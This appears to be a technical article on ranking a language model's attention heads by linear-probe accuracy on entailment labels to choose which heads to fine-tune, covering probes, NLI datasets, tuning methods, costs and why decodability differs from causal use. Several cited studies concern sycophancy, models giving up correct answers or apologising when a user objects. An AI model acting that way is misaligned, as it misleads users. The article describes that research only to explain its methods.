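# Ranking attention heads by linear-probe accuracy to choose which ones to fine-tune

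## Attention heads, linear probes and entailment labels

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a task by training it further on examples of that task. One proposal is to fine-tune only some of the attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that gather information from earlier parts of the text, and to choose them with a test that takes little compute. An experimenter trains a small linear classifier (a linear probe) on each head's output and measures how often it predicts the correct label on examples it has not seen. The experimenter then fine-tunes the heads with the most accurate probes and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Here, the labels indicate whether the first sentence in a pair entails or contradicts the second.

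No published study seems to have used linear-probe accuracy on entailment labels to choose which attention heads to fine-tune. Each step is familiar, though, and several similar methods exist, some of which use labels for true and false answers instead.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in the layers as a series of additions to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

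Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention block first carries information from one position to another, and then a small feedforward network, the MLP, processes each position separately.

The attention block has $H$ heads, and each head has its own matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Write $x_j$ for the stream vector at position $j$ as it enters layer $l$, and leave out normalisation, which only clutters the formulas. At position $t$, head $h$ first computes a weight for every position up to and including $t$:

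$$a_{t,j}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_t W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then takes a weighted average of the vectors $x_j W_V$, each of which has only $d_h$ numbers:

$$z^{(l,h)}_t=\sum_{j\le t} a_{t,j}\,x_j W_V$$

This vector, $z^{(l,h)}$, is the head output, and it is what the probe gets as input.

The layer now joins its $H$ head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by the output projection $W_O$. That looks like a step in which the heads blur together, but Ferrando and colleagues point out that one can cut $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, and write the same operation as a sum:

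$$[z^{(l,1)},\dots,z^{(l,H)}]\,W_O=\sum_{h=1}^{H} z^{(l,h)}\,W_O^{(l,h)}$$

So each head makes a separate contribution to the stream. Adding an offset vector $v$ to one head's output shifts the stream by exactly $v\,W_O^{(l,h)}$ at that layer. Once the contributions are summed, they can't be told apart from the stream alone, which is why the probe goes before the projection.

Wang and Veitch (2025) used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA model, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Alpaca-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total. Each head outputs 128 numbers, and the residual stream has 4,096.

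A head's output can affect the model's answer in two ways. It is added directly to the final sum that sets the next-token scores, and it becomes part of the input to every later layer. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the residual stream as a shared channel between layers. A head in layer 20 takes its input from a stream that already contains the outputs of the previous nineteen layers, so whatever a probe finds in the head's output may have been computed by those layers.

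### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared the probes to thermometers: instruments that take a reading at many places without disturbing the thing they measure. For a single attention head and two labels, the probe is ordinary logistic regression:

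$$p(y=1\mid z)=\sigma(w\cdot z+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Here $y=1$ could stand for entailment and $y=0$ for contradiction. The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in the head output, and $b$ is a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label. The probe's decision boundary is flat and is meant to separate entailed pairs from contradicted ones. With three labels, a softmax over $Wz+b$ replaces the sigmoid, and $W$ has one row of weights per label.

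Training a probe on a frozen model changes only $w$ and $b$. The experimenter runs the model over the sentence pairs once, stores the head outputs, and fits the classifiers to the stored vectors. For a 128-number head output, a two-label probe has 129 parameters, so even a thousand probes take little compute to train. The fitting problem is also convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so it has no suboptimal local minima, and a head's low score is not due to where its probe's training started.

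*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) fitted one probe per head in LLaMA-7B to separate true from false answers. Many probes were about 50% accurate, which is chance, while the best reached 83.3%. This wide spread makes ranking the heads look worthwhile.

Probe accuracy measures how well a probe can read a label from a head's activation, rather than how much information the activation contains. Alain and Bengio found that probe error in the image network ResNet-50 fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they tested, even though processing an input cannot add information about it. The later layers had rearranged the information so that a linear boundary could pick it out. A head with a low score may therefore still carry the label in a form the probe cannot use. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's performance depends on the choice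 of classifier and the dataset used to train and test it, as well as on the model under study, so a head's accuracy is specific to the probe and data used.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Natural language inference is the task of judging how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. Take this premise: *The noon ferry left the island with forty passengers on board.*

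- Entailment: *There were people on the ferry when it left.*
- Contradiction: *The noon ferry left the island empty.*
- Neutral: *Most of the passengers were going home from a holiday.*

The third hypothesis may well be true, but the premise doesn't settle it.

These relations are looser than the logical relations of the same name. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying each pair to a scene. They showed crowdworkers a photo's caption without the photo, and asked for one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The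 resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs, of which 550,152 are for training.

Photo captions cover a narrow range of English. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same method on ten genres of text and speech, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training set, so a researcher can test a head's probe on kinds of English it did not train on, which helps show whether the probe has learned about entailment or about captions.

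The third common dataset, SICK, is much smaller. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. It has about 10,000 sentence pairs, each with an entailment label and a score for how related the two sentences are in meaning. Only 4,500 of the pairs are for training, and Bowman and colleagues warn that the dataset's partly automatic construction left some spurious patterns in the data.

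All three datasets use the same three labels, but researchers often merge or drop some of them, so a head with 70% probe accuracy could be doing much better than guessing or no better than always giving one answer. Guessing gets 50% on equal numbers of entailment and contradiction examples, and 33% on equal numbers of all three labels. If an experimenter merges contradiction and neutral into "not entailed", a classifier that always gives that answer scores 66% on SNLI and 71% on SICK, by Bowman and colleagues' count.

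People disagree about the labels too. In the part of SNLI that several annotators checked, individual judgements matched the majority label 89% of the time, and all five annotators agreed on only 58% of pairs. Agreement was lowest for the neutral label. A probe that only distinguishes entailment from contradiction leaves out this least reliable label, which also makes the task easier.

### Why tune only part of a model

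Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a model with billions of them. The usual way to reduce this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains a correction to it, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable parameters instead of about 16.8 million.

*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) freezes all of a model's weights and trains only an offset vector for each chosen head. The main experiments used 32 heads in Llama 2-7B, or 4,096 trained parameters, and at most 500 training examples per task. Across seven tasks, the method did about as well as LoRA while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters.

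In *From Parameters to Data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 10% of the heads on 10% of the examples. They reported a gain of 8.3 percentage points over strong baselines and a sevenfold reduction in total time. Their pipeline selects heads and examples together, so the gain doesn't show how much the choice of heads contributed.

The other attraction is less forgetting, which is the tendency of a model trained hard on one task to get worse at others. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming examples and then tested it on general common sense and science. The model averaged 0.414 on these tests after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after rank-64 LoRA. But the LoRA model also learned less programming, scoring 0.417 on a coding benchmark after four passes through the data, against 0.497 for full fine-tuning at its best.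 When trained on mathematics, a rank-256 LoRA model forgot almost as much as a fully fine-tuned one.

So some of the protection against forgetting comes from learning less, but probably not all of it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, though this advantage reversed at large learning rates. Training few parameters also doesn't prevent forgetting entirely. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), models trained with plain LoRA still lost a good deal of their earlier ability, and adding a penalty on harmful changes recovered roughly four percentage points.

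LoRA usually updates every layer, so these results apply to head selection only by analogy. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Assigning different heads to different tasks reduced forgetting in a model that learned the tasks one after another. However, the paper tested fairly small models on few tasks, and it ranked heads using gradients, not probes.

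These reasons for tuning few heads apply equally to any choice of heads. Thirty-two heads drawn at random have as few parameters as the thirty-two with the most accurate probes, so ranking heads is worth doing only if tuning the top-ranked ones teaches the model the task better, or does less harm, than tuning others would.

### Reading, using and training a head

Probe ranking measures whether a label is decodable from a head, and then proceeds as if that showed where training will pay off. The usual reason for expecting this is that the model relies on the heads where the label shows up. That makes three questions, and each calls for its own experiment:

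- **Can the label be read from this head?** Probe accuracy answers this. The model stays frozen, and its own answers play no part.
- **Does the model use this head?** To find out, an experimenter removes or alters the head's output and watches how much the model's answers change. The size of the change is the head's causal importance.
- **Does training this head help?** Here the experimenter trains the head, keeps everything else fixed, and measures the improvement on new examples. That improvement is the tuning gain.

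A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov attributes this to how probes are built, since the probe is trained separately from the model and never takes the model's predictions into account. A head could write a perfectly decodable entailment signal into the residual stream without later layers using it.

The parts of a model that it uses for a task may also not be the best parts to train. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they corrupted the subject of the sentence with noise, restored the clean internal states a few layers at a time, and recorded how far the right answer recovered. They then rewrote the fact by editing the weights of a single layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in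 editing success, and adding the results of the location test raised this to 94.8%. The study edited MLP layers one fact at a time, which is very different from training attention heads on thousands of sentence pairs. Still, the location test was causal, which is stronger evidence than a probe gives, and it helped very little in choosing where to edit.

Wang and Veitch found that edits trained at randomly chosen heads often made Alpaca as truthful as edits trained at the heads with the most accurate probes. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) had found a similar mismatch between the probe accuracy of whole layers in BERT and the benefit of keeping their pretrained weights. They randomized the weights of some layers, fine-tuned the entire network, and compared the results with each layer's probe accuracy. They tested sentiment,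 grammatical acceptability, and whether a sentence answers a question, which is related to entailment. Probes on the first six layers did barely better than chance on all three tasks, yet keeping the pretrained weights of those layers produced large gains after fine-tuning.

With only 500 training examples, the layers that helped fine-tuning matched the layers where probes did well much more closely than they did with more data. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a small dataset permits only a few updates before the model overfits, so fine-tuning has to rely on features the model already has, much as a probe does. If the same holds for heads, probe ranking should be more likely to work with a few hundred labelled pairs than with all of SNLI.

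## How heads are scored, selected and tuned

To rank heads by probe accuracy, an experimenter needs a few hundred labelled sentence pairs or more, one pass of the frozen model over them, and a small logistic regression for each head. With entailment labels, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the premise-hypothesis pairs into training, validation and test sets, and write every pair into the same text template.
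2. Run the frozen model on the training and validation pairs. For every head, record the output $z^{(l,h)}$ at one chosen token, before $W_O$ mixes the heads.
3. Fit one probe per head on the training pairs.
4. Score each head by the share of validation pairs that its probe labels correctly.
5. Sort the heads by score and keep the top $K$.
6. Freeze the rest of the model and train those $K$ heads on the training pairs.
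7. Measure the tuned model's accuracy on the test pairs.

If $V$ is the validation set, $y_i$ the correct label of pair $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(l,h)}$ the label that the head's probe predicts, the score is

$$S(l,h)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y_i^{(l,h)}=y_i\right]$$

Here is the selection for a made-up model with six heads and $K=3$. The accuracies are invented.

| Head | Validation accuracy | Rank | Step 6 |
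|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 20 | 54% | 6 | frozen |
| Layer 11, head 3 | 72% | 3 | tuned |
| Layer 14, head 9 | 84% | 1 | tuned |
| Layer 14, head 27 | 79% | 2 | tuned |
| Layer 19, head 6 | 71% | 4 | frozen |
| Layer 30, head 15 | 63% | 5 | frozen |

The lowest-scoring selected head has a probe accuracy one percentage point above that of the highest-scoring rejected head. With 500 validation pairs, that gap is five pairs, and another sample could easily reverse it. The rule also scores each head separately, so it would keep both heads in layer 14 even if they carried the same information.

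The experimenter can discard the probes after step 5. Step 6 trains the heads through the model's own output, usually by minimising the cross-entropy of the correct answer word, such as *yes* for entailment and *no* for contradiction. One could instead put a new classifier on top of the model, but it would also learn from the labels, making it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the heads.

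### Inference-Time Intervention

This way of scoring heads comes from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues designed to make a model's answers more truthful without training its weights. They used TruthfulQA, which contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and several false answers, giving 5,918 labeled question-answer pairs. They joined each question to its answer and recorded every head's output at the last token. They then fitted the probes on four fifths of the data and ranked the heads by accuracy on the rest.

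ITI then adds an offset vector to each of the top $K$ heads while the model writes its answer:

$$z^{(l,h)}\leftarrow z^{(l,h)}+\alpha\,\sigma^{(l,h)}\,\theta^{(l,h)}$$

The unit vector $\theta$ gives the direction of the shift, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For the direction, Li and colleagues used the average head output on true answers minus the average on false ones, which worked better than the probe's weight vector $w$. They scored LLaMA-7B by multiplying its rate of truthful answers by its rate of informative ones. The unmodified model scored 30.5%, compared with 31.2% for shifts along random directions, 34.8% along the probe weights, and 42.3% along the difference in means.

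The probe direction and the difference in means differ when a head's outputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The probe gives less weight to the high-variance directions, while the difference in means ignores variance. So even within a well-chosen head, the direction that best predicted the label was fairly poor for changing the answer.

Yin and colleagues describe ITI as one case of a more general recipe that scores every head with some function, selects the top $K$ as targets, and gives each target an offset vector. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) kept ITI's scoring function but changed the labels, training probes to detect whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They preferred probes because validation accuracy suggests where to intervene before any intervention is tried. With a difference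 in means alone, they argue, one has to try the interventions to find the best place.

In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) ranked the same model's heads twice, once with labels for writing style and once with labels for truth. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped but were not identical, so the choice of label affects which heads get picked.

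Entailment labels can go in the same slot. Only $y_i$ changes, and steps 3 to 5 stay as they are.

ITI's offset is harder to apply to entailment labels. With truthfulness labels, pushing every answer towards "true" is an improvement, but entailment and contradiction are each the correct answer for some pairs. An offset computed as the entailment average minus the contradiction average would push the model towards answering *entailment* every time, which helps only if the model was giving that answer too rarely. With entailment labels, there is therefore a much stronger reason to train the heads than to add a precomputed vector.

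### Preparing the sentence pairs

The template should end just before the answer, for example with "Does the first sentence entail the second? Answer:". If the template included the answer word, a probe could score highly on a head that merely copied it. Li and colleagues included the answers, but their labels described the answers.

A head draws only on the current token and earlier ones, so nothing recorded at the premise's tokens can show how the premise relates to a later hypothesis. The last token comes after both sentences and is also where the model starts its answer. Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues recorded there, as did *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), a study of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

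Probing only at the last token can miss heads whose useful output comes at an earlier token. In the ferry example, a head might compare *empty* with *forty passengers* at the word *empty* and pass the result to later layers through the residual stream. Its output at the last token could then be useless to a probe. Averaging each head's output over the hypothesis tokens would catch some of these heads, but it would also dilute a signal that appears at only one word.

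Tuning a head usually affects tokens other than the one chosen for probing. Yin and colleagues trained one offset per head and added it at every position, although ITI's probes had scored the heads only at the last token.

The number of labels can change how heads rank. Suppose one head separates neutral pairs from the rest perfectly but can't tell entailment from contradiction, while another separates entailment from contradiction perfectly but can't recognise neutral pairs. With equal numbers of all three labels, both can reach about 67% accuracy, so they rank equally. Without the neutral pairs, the first head falls to 50% and the second rises to 100%. It therefore makes sense to rank heads using the same labels the tuned model will have to produce.

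Unequal classes also distort the scores. TruthfulQA has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe can reach about 56% accuracy by always predicting "false". Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by using one positive and one negative response for each question. SNLI's annotators wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels for every caption, so keeping each set of three together gives roughly equal classes. Each set should also go entirely into either training or validation, so that probes aren't validated on premises they were trained on.

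The test pairs have to stay out of both the ranking and the tuning. Picking the best of 1,024 validation scores favours heads that scored well by chance, so the selected heads' scores are probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues set aside half of the questions for testing, split the other half four to one for fitting and ranking, and then swapped the halves. However, they had already set $K$ and $\alpha$ on 81 questions, and the two test halves together cover the whole dataset, so those questions seem to have been reused in testing. The effect is probably small because only two values were set this way.

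The same training pairs can be used for both the probes and the tuning. Yin and colleagues used theirs to select heads and then to train the offsets.

### Choosing how many heads to keep

Li and colleagues say they have no theoretical argument for the best $K$. They tried a range of values for $K$ and the strength $\alpha$, and settled on 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads with $\alpha=15$. Genadi and colleagues also ran a grid search over the number of heads and the strength.

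When the heads will be trained, the best $K$ depends on how much of each head is trainable. Yin and colleagues trained only offsets, and accuracy on two reasoning tasks kept rising until they included 10 to 20% of the heads. They suggest that smaller sets had too few trainable parameters to learn the task. They used 3% of the heads to keep parameters to a minimum and 10% for a better balance. Smaller sets also needed higher learning rates, so comparing two values of $K$ fairly requires tuning the learning rate for each.

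Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, trained far more of each head. Their method, pinpoint tuning, was meant to stop models from giving in when a user challenges a correct answer. It ranks heads by path patching: replace one head's output with its output on an altered prompt, and see how much the answer changes. On Llama-2-13B, the share of correct answers that survived a challenge depended heavily on the number of heads tuned:

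| Heads tuned | Correct answers kept after a challenge |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5% |
| 16 | 69.0% |
| 32 | 76.8% |
| 48 | 83.0% |
| 64 | 86.7% |

A second measure, how often the model declined to apologise, levelled off at 32 heads. Chen and colleagues chose 64 heads for this model and scaled the number to 32 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 192 for the 70-billion one. Later papers used similar numbers. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) tuned 48 heads, citing the levelling-off near 32, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tuned 32 of 576. But a $K$ that suits one model and one behaviour may not suit entailment in another model, so a short sweep on validation data is worth running.

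The sorted scores are worth plotting before the sweep, because sometimes no small group of heads stands out. CORAL recorded 960 heads in DeepSeek-7B-Chat and trained a small neural network on each to predict the gap between the model's confidence and whether its answer was right. The best head explained only 8.5% of the variation. The top 48 heads (5%) accounted for 15.8% of the summed positive scores, about three times an even share, but a top-48 rule would still freeze the heads that hold most of the signal. CORAL used a different kind of label and a more flexible probe, so entailment scores may well be more concentrated.

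### What it means to tune a head

The lightest option is to train only an offset vector $v$ for each selected head:

$$z^{(l,h)}\leftarrow z^{(l,h)}+v^{(l,h)}$$

This has the same form as ITI's offset, but training sets the vector. Yin and colleagues found that learned offsets worked much better than ITI's computed ones. After training, the offsets add almost no computation when the model runs. Li and colleagues point out that the shifts in one layer add up to a single constant vector, $\sum_h v^{(l,h)}W_O^{(l,h)}$, which can be stored as a bias after the output projection.

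An offset is the same for every sentence pair, so it can't by itself distinguish entailment from contradiction. It can help only by correcting a bias towards one answer or by changing how later layers process their input. A single head's offset can shift the residual stream only within the 128 or so dimensions that its block of $W_O$ writes to, but offsets on all the heads in a layer can usually produce any shift. Choosing which heads to tune therefore determines which layers can shift the residual stream and in which directions.

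Scaling factors are equally cheap. Here each number in the head output gets its own multiplier:

$$z^{(l,h)}\leftarrow\left(1+a^{(l,h)}\right)\odot z^{(l,h)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. If an entry of $a$ is $-1$, the corresponding number becomes zero, and if it is $1$, the number doubles. Unlike an offset, scaling makes a change that depends on the input, but it can only strengthen or weaken what the head already produces. In their own method, Yin and colleagues trained scaling factors to choose heads, then discarded the factors and trained offsets on the chosen heads.

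Pinpoint tuning trains the selected heads' own weights. In models where each head has its own slice of the query, key, value and output matrices, Chen and colleagues trained all four slices and froze everything else, including the MLPs. The query and key slices determine which tokens the head attends to, while the value and output slices determine what it takes from those tokens and adds to the residual stream.

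The output slice is where high probe accuracy has its most direct use. Let $w$ be the probe's weights, written as a column, and let $u$ be any direction in the residual stream, written as a row. Adding the matrix $wu$ to the head's output slice gives

$$z\left(W_O^{(l,h)}+w\,u\right)=z\,W_O^{(l,h)}+(z\cdot w)\,u$$

The head now adds a large amount of $u$ when the probe's score is high and a small or negative amount when it is low. So if a probe predicts the label accurately, a very simple change to the output slice can pass that label to the rest of the model, in a direction that raises the score of the right answer word. This is a good reason to expect probe ranking to help when the output slice is trainable, but a much weaker one for offset tuning, since an offset can't vary with $z$. A head with a poor probe score may still become useful, because training its query, key and value slices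 can change what information it collects.

Software usually stores the query weights for all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so freezing that matrix would freeze every head in the layer. To train only the selected heads, experimenters commonly set the gradients for the other heads' slices of the matrix to zero. But the AdamW optimiser also shrinks weights slightly at every step, whatever their gradients, so the "frozen" slices will still change unless the experimenter turns off weight decay or restores them after each update.

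Low-rank updates sit between offsets and full slices. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, applied them to the value slices of selected heads in models that process images and text. The correction for one head is

$$\Delta W_V^{(l,h)}=s\,A^{(l)}B^{(l,h)}$$

All the selected heads in a layer share the $d \times r$ matrix $A^{(l)}$, and each has its own small $r \times d_h$ matrix $B^{(l,h)}$. Unselected heads get no correction. The scale $s$ includes a factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of heads selected in the layer. Without it, layers with many selected heads would receive larger total updates. The factor corrects for this exactly only if the heads' updates are uncorrelated.

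Luo and colleagues changed the values only at image tokens, so their preference for the value slices may not hold for text. An entailment model might need to attend to different words, which would require changing the queries or keys. Low-rank updates can cover all four slices, and Chen and colleagues also combined LoRA with pinpoint tuning. With this combination, Llama-2-13B declined to apologise 86.3% of the time, up from 71.9% when the selected heads were trained in full, and it kept about the same share of its correct answers. A smaller update to each head was evidently enough for that task.

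### Heads that share keys and values

In many newer models, heads share some of their four slices. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention to make text generation faster. This method divides a layer's query heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and one set of values. If each head has its own group, this is ordinary attention, and if there is only one group, every head in the layer uses the same keys and values.

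Probe ranking still works under grouped-query attention, because each query head computes its own attention weights and so has its own output $z^{(l,h)}$. Tuning a single head is a problem, because the heads in a group share a value slice; with 32 query heads in eight groups, each slice serves four heads. If the experimenter trains the slice for one selected head, the outputs of the other three also change, even though the procedure was meant to leave them fixed.

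Because heads in the same group share keys and values, Chen and colleagues trained only the query and output slices in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. The tuned head can then change where it attends and what it adds to the residual stream, but it still uses its group's keys and values. One could instead select and tune whole groups, perhaps ranking them by their heads' average probe accuracy, though this is less precise. Offsets and scaling factors avoid the problem because they act on each head's output, after the shared step.

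### What it costs on Llama 2-7B

Llama 2-7B has the same dimensions as Alpaca-7B, with 1,024 heads of size 128 and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. None of its heads share keys or values.

The experimenter records $1{,}024\times128=131{,}072$ numbers for each sentence pair. At two bytes each, 5,000 pairs take up about 1.3 gigabytes, and the full SNLI training set would take up about 144 gigabytes. The two-label probes have 132,096 parameters in total.

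An offset has one number for each entry of the head output, so tuning 96 heads, or 9.4% of the model's heads, takes

$$96\times128=12{,}288$$

parameters. The probes that choose the heads have more than ten times as many.

Each full slice is a 4,096 by 128 matrix or the reverse, with 524,288 weights. All four slices of one head have

$$4\times4{,}096\times128=2{,}097{,}152$$

weights. This matches Chen and colleagues' count of 67.1 million for 32 heads in the same model. Their count for 32 heads in Mistral-7B is half as large, 33.6 million, because there they trained only two slices per head.

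A rank-8 update to one slice has $8\times(4{,}096+128)=33{,}792$ parameters. Updating only the value slices of 96 heads takes about 3.2 million parameters. Sharing the larger matrix within each layer, as Luo and colleagues do, would reduce this to about 750,000 if the heads were spread over 20 layers.

| What the experimenter trains | Per head | 96 heads | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset vector | 128 | 12,288 | 0.0002% |
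| Offset and scaling factors | 256 | 24,576 | 0.0004% |
| Rank-8 updates to all four slices | 135,168 | about 13.0 million | 0.2% |
| Full query and output slices | 1,048,576 | about 100.7 million | 1.5% |
| All four full slices | 2,097,152 | about 201.3 million | 3.0% |

Training one head in full takes 16,384 times as many parameters as giving it an offset. A model can memorise 500 labelled pairs far more easily when 201 million weights are trained than when 12,288 offset values are, so training heads in full requires closer monitoring on validation data.

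Freezing everything except the attention weights saves more memory than choosing among the heads. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* calculates that the gradients for Mistral-7B take 27.0 gibibytes when every weight is trainable, 5.0 when only the attention weights are, and 2.5 when only half of the heads are. A set of 96 heads would need even less. A comparison between probe ranking and another way of choosing heads has to keep both $K$ and the tuning method the same, because a difference in trainable parameters could otherwise explain the result.

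## Why probe accuracy can differ from causal importance

The case for tuning the heads with the most accurate probes has five steps:

1. A probe can decode the label from the head's output.
2. The head adds this information to the residual stream, and doesn't merely copy what the stream already held.
3. Later layers use what the head adds.
4. Training the head therefore improves the model's answers.
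5. The heads that score best one at a time also work well as a set.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks findings about a component from weakest to strongest: a correlation, decodability, an effect of intervening on the component, a causal contribution specific to the task, and a role in the mechanism. A probe, however accurate, can establish only decodability, meaning that the information can be read from the head's activations.

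Even for step 1, a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the label, as word frequency does with part of speech. For example, if contradicted hypotheses contain *not* more often than entailed ones, a probe will score above chance on a head that only registers *not*.

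### Copies of what the stream already holds

Suppose an earlier layer has worked out the label and written it into the stream along a direction $u$, so that $x_t = c + y\,u$, with $y=1$ for entailment, $y=-1$ for contradiction and $c$ standing for everything else. A head that attends mostly to the current token then outputs roughly

$$z_t \approx x_t W_V = c\,W_V + y\,(u\,W_V)$$

A probe can decode $y$ from the head's output unless $W_V$ cancels $u$ or variation in $c$ obscures the signal. The head has not helped compute entailment, and if an experimenter removes its output, later layers can still use $y\,u$ from the residual stream. Any later head that attends to this token can reach high probe accuracy in the same way.

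High probe accuracy may be common among heads. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) ranked the heads of a robot-control model by how well they classified examples, and even the worst 20 heads reached 81.25% accuracy. This could happen because heads copy the same information or because many heads compute it independently.

One partial check is to train a second probe on the residual stream at the same token, as it enters the layer. If this probe is as accurate as the head's probe, the head may only be copying information already present at that token. If it is much less accurate, the head has at least brought the information from another token.

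### Information that no later layer uses

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a small example of a network with perfectly decodable information that has no effect on its output. The network adds three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. It has three hidden units, which compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and its output is a weighted sum of them with weights 0, 1 and 0. For the inputs 2, 5 and 4, the network computes:

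| Hidden unit | Value | Output weight | Network's output if the unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i+j$ | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| $i+j+k$ | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| $k$ | 4 | 0 | 11 |

In a network that sums three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, a linear probe reads $i+j$ from one unit and $k$ from another without error. But the network multiplies the $i+j$ unit by zero, so changing that unit's value from 7 to 0 or 100 leaves the output at 11. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Similarly, a probe can accurately read information from an attention head even when that information doesn't affect the model's output.

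In the paper's main experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on entailment between pairs of sentences full of quantifiers and negation, and probed it for how matching words in the two sentences were related. The probes were close to 100% accurate at every position except special marker tokens, so accuracy alone could not have shown which positions the model relied on.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found unused information in an image model they trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes on activations from the parts of the image containing objects predicted the count with over 90% accuracy. But replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. The model answers from a separate summary token, and Huang and Chang suggest that attention no longer carries the count to that token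 in these layers.

Steering experiments on language models give similar results. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained logistic regression probes on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the next-token probabilities. Another measure predicted steering success better: how often the model's output matrix, applied to the residual stream at a middle layer, already gave the right word. Across 24 concepts, the best score on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the best steering effect. Some of that correlation comes from concepts that scored zero on both, and without the low-scoring concepts it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

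Later layers may also use a component's information in a way that works against the right answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched four models for components whose weights promote or suppress words for *true* and *false*. Some had no effect on the model's true-or-false verdicts, and others opposed them. In Qwen2.5-7B, giving one late neuron the value it had on the opposite statement raised the combined margin in favour of the correct verdicts by 5.7, from a baseline of 18.8. Most of these components were neurons, but if a head behaved this way, probe accuracy would not reveal it. Logistic regression can flip the sign of its weights, so it scores a head that opposes the right answer as highly as one that supports it.

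### Important heads with chance-level probes

Huang and Chang also found the reverse mismatch. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the parts of the image containing objects. But copying an object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from one to two.

An attention head can matter even when its probe is at chance, because it moves information the model needs for a later comparison. In the ferry example, one head might copy *forty passengers* from the premise to the last token, where an MLP compares it with *empty*. The head's output would be much the same for the entailed, neutral and contradicted hypotheses, so its probe would be at chance, but the comparison would fail without it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a simple case. To predict a closing bracket,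 the model has to attend to the matching opening bracket, and the paper measures this from the attention weights instead of training a probe.

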